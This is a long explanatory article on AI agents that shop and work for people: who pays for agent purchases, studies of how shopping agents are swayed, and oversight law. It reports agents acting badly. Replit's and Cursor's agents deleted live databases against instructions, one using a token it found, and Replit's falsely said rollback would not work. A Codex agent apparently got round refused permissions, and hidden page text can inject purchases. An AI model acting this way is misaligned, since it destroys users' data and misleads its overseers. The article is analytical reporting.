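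A customer who gives an agent access is in a weaker position. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, which covers US debit cards, a customer who lends a card to a relative or colleague is fully liable if that person goes beyond what they agreed, until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer use the card. For credit cards, liability under Regulation Z depends on whether the person who used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and whether the cardholder benefited. Regulators wrote these rules for people, and how they apply to software is unsettled, but the comparison is unfavorable to Fowler. He had given Operator access to an account with a saved card, Operator looked to Instacart like a legitimate customer, and he received the eggs.

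Under UK law, whether a payment was authorised depends on whether the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. A bank's record that somebody used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. This may help a customer whose agent ignored an instruction not to buy, but it will help less if the customer signed a mandate.

The right to return goods may matter more. In the UK and the EU, a consumer can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. This right would cover the shirt and the shoes but not fresh eggs or a hotel room booked for a particular date. The US has no general federal right to return an online purchase, so the customer depends on the shop's policy.

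| What happened | Who probably bears the loss in the US | Who probably bears the loss in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| **A thief used a stolen card** | Mostly the bank or the shop | Mostly the bank or the shop |
| **The agent bought unsuitable shoes within the signed conditions** | The customer, unless the shop accepts returns | The customer, who can usually cancel within 14 days |
| **The agent bought a shirt when told only to look** | Probably the customer, who gave it access | Unsettled, but the customer can usually cancel within 14 days |
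| **The shop sent faulty shoes** | The shop; a credit-card holder can dispute the charge | The shop; the card issuer shares liability for credit-card purchases over £100 and up to £30,000 |

Prompt injection makes theft harder to distinguish from a bad choice. Text hidden on a web page could lead a customer's agent, acting with valid access, to buy gift cards for a criminal. The customer is plainly a victim of fraud, but a bank could still argue that the agent was authorised.

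In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, the head of an identity-verification company, says that in practice banks treat an agent's purchases as the customer's responsibility. Kiplinger names American Express as the only credit card provider that offers protection against an agent's incorrect purchases. Painter recommends giving an agent read-only access, or a separate account whose limited balance caps any loss.

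Approving a purchase gives customers a chance to stop a mistake, but it can also weaken their case if they dispute the purchase later. Although ChatGPT Wallet preserves a card's existing protections for eligible disputes, customers who approved a purchase with a fingerprint will struggle to call it unauthorised, which leaves them responsible for mistakes they missed.

### How shopping agents choose

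An agent that asks before every payment can still choose the wrong product. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, with eight products shown in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and added labels such as "Sponsored" at random. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each viewed between 3,700 and 4,000 of these pages and chose one product from each.

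The models followed exact instructions well and almost never exceeded a stated budget or picked the wrong colour. They did worse when asked simply to find a good product. When one item was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time.

Small details on the page had large effects. These are the estimated chances that each model would choose a product it would otherwise have chosen 10% of the time:

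| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The shop labels it "Overall Pick"** | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| **Its rating rises by 0.1 stars** | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| **The shop labels it "Sponsored"** | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Position also affected what the models chose. With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, a product moved from the bottom row to the top could cost roughly twice as much and remain equally attractive. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move was worth about 17% of the price. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the preference switched from the bottom row to the top. A model update can therefore change what a customer's agent buys even when nothing in the shop has changed.

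Sellers can exploit these habits. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent, without inventing any features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but the most successful added 23.6 points.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this kind of persuasion in money. They showed models two matched products, either headphones or coffee machines, and added one sentence to the description of one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The extra price at that point is what the sentence is worth to the seller. Across 113,472 trials, the answer varied greatly from one sentence and one model to another. For headphones, the extra price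 was:

| Sentence added by the seller | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"A popular choice."** | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| **"Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers."** | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| **"Recommended by audio experts."** | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| **"Only a few left in stock."** | 1.6% | 0% | 0.0% |

For $130 headphones, the best-seller sentence would let the seller charge GPT-4o's user about $17 more. Some of this is reasonable, since popularity and expert advice are useful information if they are true. The same sentence about audio experts raised the price GPT-4o would accept for a coffee machine by only 1.9%, so the model did take some account of relevance. But it also accepted a 22.3% higher price for headphones that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" than for a pair that "1 out of 10 buyers returns", though the two descriptions mean the same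 thing. The low figures for Claude Sonnet partly reflect its strong preference for lower prices and don't prove that the sentences had no effect on it.

People can be persuaded too, but apparently less than agents can. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found in experiments that differences in order, rating, price and persuasive wording shifted human choices by about 4 to 10 percentage points and some agents' choices by more than 90. A large shift isn't always a fault, because a sensible shopper would always take the cheaper of two identical products. But whoever controls the page can have much more influence over what an agent buys than over what a person buys.

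These models are all older than the ones behind today's consumer agents, and the tests left out things a real shopper would use, such as the text of reviews. The figures probably don't apply exactly to today's agents. The differences between models, and between versions of one model, are a good reason to test each new release.

An approval screen gives little protection against this sort of mistake. It might correctly show the user a pair of headphones for $147, but it doesn't show the equivalent pair for $130 that the agent passed over. The user also has no grounds for a dispute, because they approved the purchase. A designer could have ordinary code find the cheapest product that meets the user's stated requirements and display it beside the agent's choice.

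### When buying without asking makes sense

Delegating shopping to an agent still saves time when the user approves the payment, because most of the time goes into searching and comparing. Fowler also had Operator look for a cheaper internet plan. It found one in about two minutes, although it misread a saving of $13 a month as a price of $13. When he asked for the full cost, it found in the small print, which many people don't read, that the bill would go up by $16 after an introductory period.

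The benefit can be greater for disabled people. A blind shopper using a screen reader may have to listen to menus, advertisements and badly labelled buttons before reaching the checkout, and somebody with limited use of their hands may find every form tiring. An agent can replace all of this with one spoken request. Frequent confirmations would reduce that benefit, especially if they require a fingerprint or a glance at the phone. But these users may also find it harder to inspect the page, so any confirmation should describe the item, the full price and the return terms in a form they can use.

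For some purchases, an agent that stops to ask for approval will miss the chance to buy. One of AP2's examples is a user who wants two concert tickets near the stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. If the agent stops to ask while the user is asleep, somebody else will get the tickets. The user has already made the important decisions, and code can enforce the price limit, though it may not be able to judge which seats are near enough to the stage.

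Purchases that are cheap and easy to return, like the refundable hotel room, are also good candidates for an unsupervised agent. If a $30 shirt is the wrong colour and the shop collects returns for free, correcting the mistake takes the customer a few minutes. The argument is weaker for somebody who can't easily repack a parcel, and it fails for anything perishable.

Groceries are the kind of small, repeated purchase that people most want to hand over, but they are hard to return, so a spending limit suits them better than a right of return. If the card had had a $10 limit, Operator could not have bought Fowler's eggs, and nobody would have had to ask him a question.

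## Agents at work inside businesses

Businesses that run agents also rely on limits set in advance, though many keep people closely involved as well. The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), first released in December 2025. Between April and November that year, the researchers surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams whose agents already had real users. Their main analysis uses the 86 survey responses about systems in regular use or on trial.

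### Short runs and fixed steps

Of the 60 people who answered a question about how long their agent works alone, 68% said the agent took fewer than ten steps before a person intervened (the paper's abstract says "at most 10"), and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the agent followed a structured workflow. One of these agents helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for a treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks.

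A number of steps doesn't show whether a person checks an action before it takes effect. If an agent sends an email at step five and somebody reads its report after step eight, the survey would count eight steps before intervention, but the email has already gone. The interviews are more informative because the teams described their limits:

- An agent that investigates faults in live systems has read-only access. It writes bug reports, and engineers decide what to change.
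- Three teams let agents make changes only in a sandbox, an isolated environment, where software checks the changes before they reach live systems.
- Another team gives its agent the same permissions as the employee who is using it.

Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and it did so inside a sandbox with automated tests.

The teams deliberately gave up some capability. Reliability was their biggest difficulty, and few had a quick way to tell whether an agent's work was right. Fifty-two percent of the deployed agents served the company's own employees. Interviewees said they started with employees because mistakes did less harm and an expert was nearby to catch them.

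Companies with a failed or embarrassing project had less reason to take part, and many respondents came through the researchers' own networks. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates. The study is better evidence of how successful teams work than of how most companies work.

### Whether autonomy grew in 2026

Models have improved a good deal since those interviews, when the leading choices included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. The 2026 figures measure different things, so they can't show whether the 68% has risen or fallen.

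Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the largest set, 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's API. About 73% of the calls appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. Some human involvement was found in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, so people were least involved in the work that is probably hardest to check. Claude classified the calls using only what passed through the API, so it would have missed anyone who reviewed the work later.

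In Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, the typical uninterrupted stretch of work stayed at about 45 seconds between October 2025 and January 2026, while the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. These figures predate the switch to auto mode as the default in August 2026, so unsupervised work has probably become more common since.

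Other sources add little. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of eleven teams at a software organisation, 32 of 33 respondents said their agent could do things such as edit files or run commands. The question didn't establish whether they used those abilities or how closely anyone supervised the agents. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software. According to the survey, people verified 69% of agents' decisions, and about half of large companies' projects were still trials. The 69% figure is close to Anthropic's 73%, but few managers could give such a share accurately without checking their logs.

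Surveys by software vendors are even weaker evidence of how often agents go "rogue". The word can cover anything from opening the wrong file to deleting a database. Respondents usually answer from memory, and a company that sells protection against agents benefits from an alarming result.

The commonly reported figure, the share of companies that have had an incident, is also a poor measure of the risk from each agent, because it rises with the number of agents a company runs. If every agent had an independent 1% chance of doing something unauthorised in a year, 1% of companies with one agent would report an incident, compared with about 63% (1 − 0.99^100) of companies with 100 agents. Detailed accounts of single incidents don't provide a rate either, but they can show which safeguard was missing.

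### SaaStr's live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app for it with Replit, a service whose agent writes software from a plain-language description. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database. SaaStr reported losing 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

The agent had permission to change live data because Replit used one database for both testing and the finished app. SaaStr hadn't realised this. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The freeze was only an instruction, like Summer Yue's request that her agent wait before deleting email. According to SaaStr, Replit had no means of enforcing the freeze.

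When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent wrongly told him that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback that covers database changes, and Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin got the data back. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. A user who accepted the agent's claim might have given up on data that was still there, or overwritten it while starting again.

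Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases for testing and live use. The company's current documentation says the agent cannot modify the live database, although for most apps it can read a copy. Unlike Lemkin's freeze, the ban on modifying the live database is enforced in code.

An agent's mistakes can still reach live data in one way, when a user publishes a new version. Replit then applies to the live database the structural changes that the agent made in the test database, which can include deleted columns. It first flags changes that could remove data, offers a trial run on a copy and waits for the user's approval. Publishing also drops a renamed column's data unless the user confirms the rename. A mistake therefore gets through only if the user misses it on the approval screen.

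### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor deleted the company's live database. The US company Anysphere makes Cursor, according to Information Age, and the agent was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in a post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a version of the system used for testing. When a login credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's storage, accepts commands from anyone with a valid API token, a kind of password for software. The agent found a token in an unrelated file and sent one request, which deleted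 the live volume in nine seconds.

PocketOS had created that token to manage its web addresses, but the token gave access to everything in the account. Crane says Railway gave no warning of this and offered no tokens with narrower access. But Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, though he admits the steps for creating a token didn't make this option obvious.

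They may both be partly right. A project token restricts its holder to a particular project, but Crane also wanted to limit which actions the holder could take there. If PocketOS needed the token to manage addresses for its live service, a token restricted to the live project might still have been able to delete the live database.

The check was missing from Railway's API. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume eleven days before PocketOS did, and a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the 48-hour window covered only the website.

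Railway kept its customers' ordinary backups in the same volume as the data, so Crane had to restore a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data, though it later did. According to Abdelwahab, the company keeps separate copies at another site in case of disasters such as a fire or a hardware failure. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery and Railway's decision to extend the 48-hour window to its API.

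PocketOS might have lost its data permanently if its agent had made a slightly different mistake. In a later support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had wiped a database's contents from the inside asked for the same rescue. The customer was told that the two cases were very different, because PocketOS's agent had deleted a whole volume through Railway's API and Railway keeps a snapshot for that. Replit's agent had also deleted data from inside the database, so the same kind of rescue might not have helped SaaStr.

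### What would have stopped the deletions

| | SaaStr, using Replit | PocketOS, using Cursor and Railway |
|---|---|---|
| **A person approving the command** | Probably, if the prompt had said that the command would erase live data. | Uncertain. The command identified the volume by a code and didn't say that it was live. |
| **A coded limit** | Yes, if the software had refused all changes during the freeze. | Not the deletion itself, but a 48-hour delay would have let PocketOS undo it. |
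| **A narrower permission** | Yes. Read-only access to live data would have been enough. | Yes, with a token that could only change web addresses or only reach the staging environment. |

Approval looks like the least dependable of the three. Lemkin plainly didn't want any changes, but he might still have approved a long technical command that made them, as most of Anthropic's paid testers approved dangerous commands. The command in the PocketOS case contained the word "volumeDelete" and a string beginning "3d2c42fb". A programmer who knew the agent was working on the test system could easily have assumed the string referred to a test volume.

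Crane suggests that Railway make users type a volume's name before deleting it. An agent can type a name too, so he wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, for example by text message. This would work better than a prompt inside Cursor because Railway, which holds the data, would enforce it whichever agent or program sent the request.

Both agents acted against written instructions. Crane says that Cursor's instructions to the model and PocketOS's own project rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When he demanded an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, in what he called a confession. A model's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence of why it acted, but Crane's practical conclusion doesn't depend on that account. He calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing" and wants the limits built into tokens and APIs.

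The drawback of narrow permissions is that somebody has to do the work the agent no longer can. For a small company without a database specialist, that may be the work it most wanted to hand over. Delaying deletions has a smaller drawback, because the agent can still do the same work and the company pays only for two more days of storage.

### How practitioners grant permissions

The people who set these permissions are often programmers, and *Let the Agent Do It?* examines how they decide. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

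Fewer than half of respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully. A third (33.6%) said they skimmed them, and a fifth (20.6%) said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that, three hours from a deadline, they read nothing, tested the result and shipped it if it worked.

These figures are self-reported, so the true ones are probably worse. The sample came from professional contacts, online forums and social media, so it may overrepresent people with strong feelings about permissions.

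Their stated limits are sensible. They distinguish clearly between looking and changing, and many refuse some kinds of access outright:

| Response to a request | Share of 107 practitioners |
|---|---|
| **More likely to allow it if it is read-only** | 98.1% |
| **More likely to allow it in an isolated environment** | 82.2% |
| **Less likely to allow it if it deletes files** | 69.2% |
| **Less likely to allow it if it doesn't fit the task** | 67.3% |
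| **Would never allow access to sensitive data** | 61.7% |
| **Would never allow full administrator access** | 56.1% |
| **Would never allow deletion** | 23.4% |

By these standards, most of them would have hesitated over the request that deleted PocketOS's data, since it was a deletion and had little to do with the task. But people can refuse a request only if they are asked, and Crane never decided to give the agent a token for the whole account. The token was in a file the agent could already read. In the same way, a practitioner who would "never" share a password may be sharing several by letting an agent search a folder.

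Even when an agent asks for permission, a refusal may not stop it. One interviewee turned down several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, while fixing a fault. The agent eventually stopped asking and carried on working, and the interviewee believed it had found a way round the refusals. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well. It had stayed within its permissions but exceeded the task, and folder permissions can't prevent that kind of overreach.

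About half of those surveyed (50.5%) set limits before the agent starts, and 40.2% sometimes let it run with little monitoring. Combining the two can be reasonable if the limits are strict. The 56.1% who wanted finer control over permissions evidently thought their tools didn't yet allow it.

### What businesses gain

Companies accept these risks because agents save them time. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 80% of people with a deployed agent gave higher productivity as a reason for building it, while only 12% mentioned reducing risk. Some of the teams interviewed said their agents finished jobs ten times faster than people did, even when each job took the agent several minutes.

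Measured gains are smaller but still substantial. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, where all three work, as the company introduced Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Over about four months, engineers who took up the tools merged roughly 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The gain did not fade during that time, and it came on top of any benefit from the other versions of Copilot that Microsoft's engineers had used for years.

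The engineers chose whether to use the agents, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers adjusted for differences between those who did and those who didn't. Earlier studies of AI coding tools had found anything from no change to an increase of more than 60%. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also point out that counting merged pull requests doesn't measure the value they deliver. An agent could raise the count by splitting one change into three.

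The result doesn't show that unsupervised agents are more productive, because colleagues commonly review a proposed change before anyone merges it. An agent can work alone for half an hour and still leave the decision to merge to a person. Companies can therefore get much of the benefit while still checking for mistakes before they affect others, although 24% more pull requests also means more to review.

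Anthropic offers more direct evidence on interruptions. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models could explain both changes, since people step in less when an agent makes fewer mistakes. The figures therefore don't show that stepping in less made the work better.

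Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. As part of its case, it cites METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Failure had no consequences in that test. A business that would lose its bookings if the agent failed needs a much higher success rate before it lets the agent work unsupervised.

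Long runs can also be expensive. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a Fortune report on staff at Meta, where the heaviest user went through 281 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) in 30 days. At $5 per million tokens, that would cost about $1.4 million.

### Customer service brings people back

In customer service, companies can save in a different way, by employing fewer people when software answers questions. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna estimated that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff. It also said that customers resolved their problems in under two minutes, down from 11, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%.

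In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person, but kept the assistant for routine questions. The episode shows that the early figures were weak evidence of service quality, since even a fall in repeat enquiries may partly reflect customers who gave up.

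Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course more fully, though on a much smaller scale. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an automated voice system, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The bank workers' union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime to cope. In August the bank apologised, accepted that it still needed the 45 roles and let the affected staff keep their jobs.

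Comparing the new system with the old service before the cuts would have been an easy precaution. Only 39% of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey had been compared with existing software or human workers. Interviewees said such comparisons are difficult because an agent often replaces a mixture of staff, software and paperwork. A call centre is one of the easier cases, since a company can send a random share of calls to the new system and ask both groups of customers a week later whether their problem is solved.

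## Who is responsible for what the system does

Responsibility is harder to assign when a guest, a receptionist, a hotel and an AI company all contributed to a mistake than when a call centre's software fails and everyone knows whose software it is.

The power to stop an action, the blame for it and the duty to pay for it can fall on different parties, though people often use the word "responsible" for all three. Suppose the hotel's assistant takes "Saturday" to mean the 19th, and the guest confirms without noticing and arrives on the 12th to find no room. The guest could have stopped the change. The receptionist, who first saw the booking that evening, gets the blame. The hotel may have to pay for a room elsewhere.

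### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator nearest to a highly automated system can end up blamed for failures they had little control over. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

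One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve, but operators took it to mean the valve had closed. They received much of the blame. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Public accounts stressed pilot error, although years of automated flying had left crews with little practice at the manual flying they suddenly had to do.

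An approval prompt can put a user in the same position. If Cursor had asked a programmer at PocketOS to approve deleting a volume identified only by a code, and the programmer had agreed, the log would have recorded a human decision to destroy the company's data. *The Interposition Problem* (Valente, 2026), posted on a discussion site hosted by the European Commission, uses the term "agency laundering" for cases where a product is deliberately designed to do this. The product makes its prompts hard to refuse, so the user formally authorises what the agent has in effect decided.

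Elish chose cases in which blame was misplaced, so they can't show how often this happens. Some operators do deserve blame. A guest with plenty of time and a screen showing "Saturday 19 December" could have caught the mistake. A fair test is whether a careful person with the same information and time would have known to refuse.

### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, extended the argument from single accidents to policy. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee such systems and argued that people mostly can't provide the required oversight. Newer experiments on approval prompts largely support his conclusion.

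Green's other objection, which would matter even if reviewers were somewhat better, is that requiring human oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable. An agency that might have had to abandon an unreliable algorithm can add a reviewer and keep using it. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can both blame the reviewer. Green proposed shifting the burden of proof to the agency, which would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency adopted the algorithm.

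A named reviewer gives people someone to complain to, and handling complaints is much easier than watching for rare errors. The person affected says what went wrong and often supplies the proof, so the reviewer doesn't have to find one bad decision among hundreds of good ones. A reviewer who misses 80% of errors in advance may still correct nearly all of those that people report.

But this works only if the harm can be undone, the affected person notices it, and the reviewer has the authority to correct it. It is also an argument for appeals, and doesn't show that a reviewer makes the original decisions safe.

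### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a dispute over two plane tickets, shows how much depends on that authority. The facts come from the ruling by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". But the page it linked to said the airline did not accept such claims after travel. Relying on the chatbot, Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the refund within a week.

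In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. A person had therefore agreed with Moffatt's complaint and passed it on, but the airline still refused to pay.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure, that its contract terms protected it, and that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took the last point, which Air Canada didn't explain, to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

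Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

- Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care.
- What the chatbot told Moffatt was untrue or misleading.
- The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer. Customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more trustworthy than another, or to check one against the other.
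- Moffatt lost money as a result.

The contract defence failed because Air Canada never produced the relevant terms. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

The damages are $20 too low by the ruling's own figures. The tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, a total of $1,640.36, but the ruling gives $1,630.36. It also gives the reduced outbound fare as $474.23, when the parts add up to $464.23. Moffatt had calculated the price difference correctly, but the tribunal mistakenly revised it to a figure that was $10 too low. A spreadsheet would have added the numbers correctly, but anyone can find these errors because the tribunal member signed the decision and published every step, which is the advantage that defenders of a named reviewer have in mind.

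### From wrong answers to wrong actions

The case is weak precedent. Hedley's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), a message to a private law mailing list, calls it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, treats it as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The case may not even concern generative AI, since Moffatt used the chatbot more than two weeks before ChatGPT's release and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked.

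A company that uses a model only to talk to customers should expect to be held responsible for the model's statements, and a correct page elsewhere on its website may not protect it. But the company's duty is to take reasonable care, so one that had tested its chatbot thoroughly, or could produce a clear contract term, might do better than Air Canada did.

Moffatt read a wrong answer and then decided to buy, so the tribunal had to consider whether relying on the answer was reasonable. That question would not arise if a hotel's agent moved a booking to the wrong week by itself, because the guest would have relied on nothing. The guest would have the simpler case that the hotel changed the booking without agreement. The tribunal's main point would still readily apply, because it would be odd to hold a company responsible for what its software says but not for what it does.

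The ruling makes a company responsible for its own system, so it applies much less well to an agent that the guest brings. If another company's assistant books the wrong dates, the hotel has told the guest nothing false and has received what looks like an ordinary booking.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight before anything goes wrong. The text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

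- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system in a safe state.

The oversight measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. The provider can build them in or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that a separate article requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone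 acts on it. That rule has exemptions for police and border control.

The word "effectively" is the weak point, because helping overseers stay aware of automation bias does not make them catch errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that setting clear standards for effective oversight is still a challenge. Planting known errors, as Anthropic's vendor did, would be an obvious way to start testing it.

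Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and it doesn't apply yet. Parliament and the member states postponed it in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the dates are now:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| **Systems used in listed areas, such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement** | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
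| **Systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices** | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way.

According to *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a system's legal category depends on where it operates, what it does and whose rights it affects, not on whether it is an "agent". An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while a customer-service agent that changes orders and issues refunds generally isn't, unless it feeds into decisions such as credit or insurance. The customer-service agent's provider must still make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI. The July amendments mention "Agentic AI" only in a list of technology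 codes for the bodies that assess systems.

### When a computer may not decide alone

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018 and isn't limited to AI. It restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing somebody a loan online is the standard example. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* summarises the regulators' view that the effects must be more than trivial.

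An organisation can still automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

Keeping decisions out of the model does not avoid Article 22. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, points out that even simple if-then software can take a decision, because the rule applies when no person is involved, however simple the program. A coded rule that cancels an account is covered just as a model's judgement would be. The interface design and the unsupervised agent are therefore equivalent under Article 22 unless a person reviews the result.

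Adding a person who clicks "approve" doesn't avoid the rule on automated decisions either. The regulators require meaningful oversight by somebody who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The Spanish regulator, AEPD, says in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that human participation must be active and not just symbolic. Otherwise, any company could escape the rule by hiring one person to press a button. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed a related loophole in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

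Meaningful review takes time. One employee with 300 account suspensions to check in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. A regulator could reasonably ask how long the reviews last, how often the reviewer changes the outcome and what happens when they do.

In the largest recent case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for automated decisions that no one reviewed. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber has since stopped the violations the authority found, but has appealed.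 Euronext reports that Uber says suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals.

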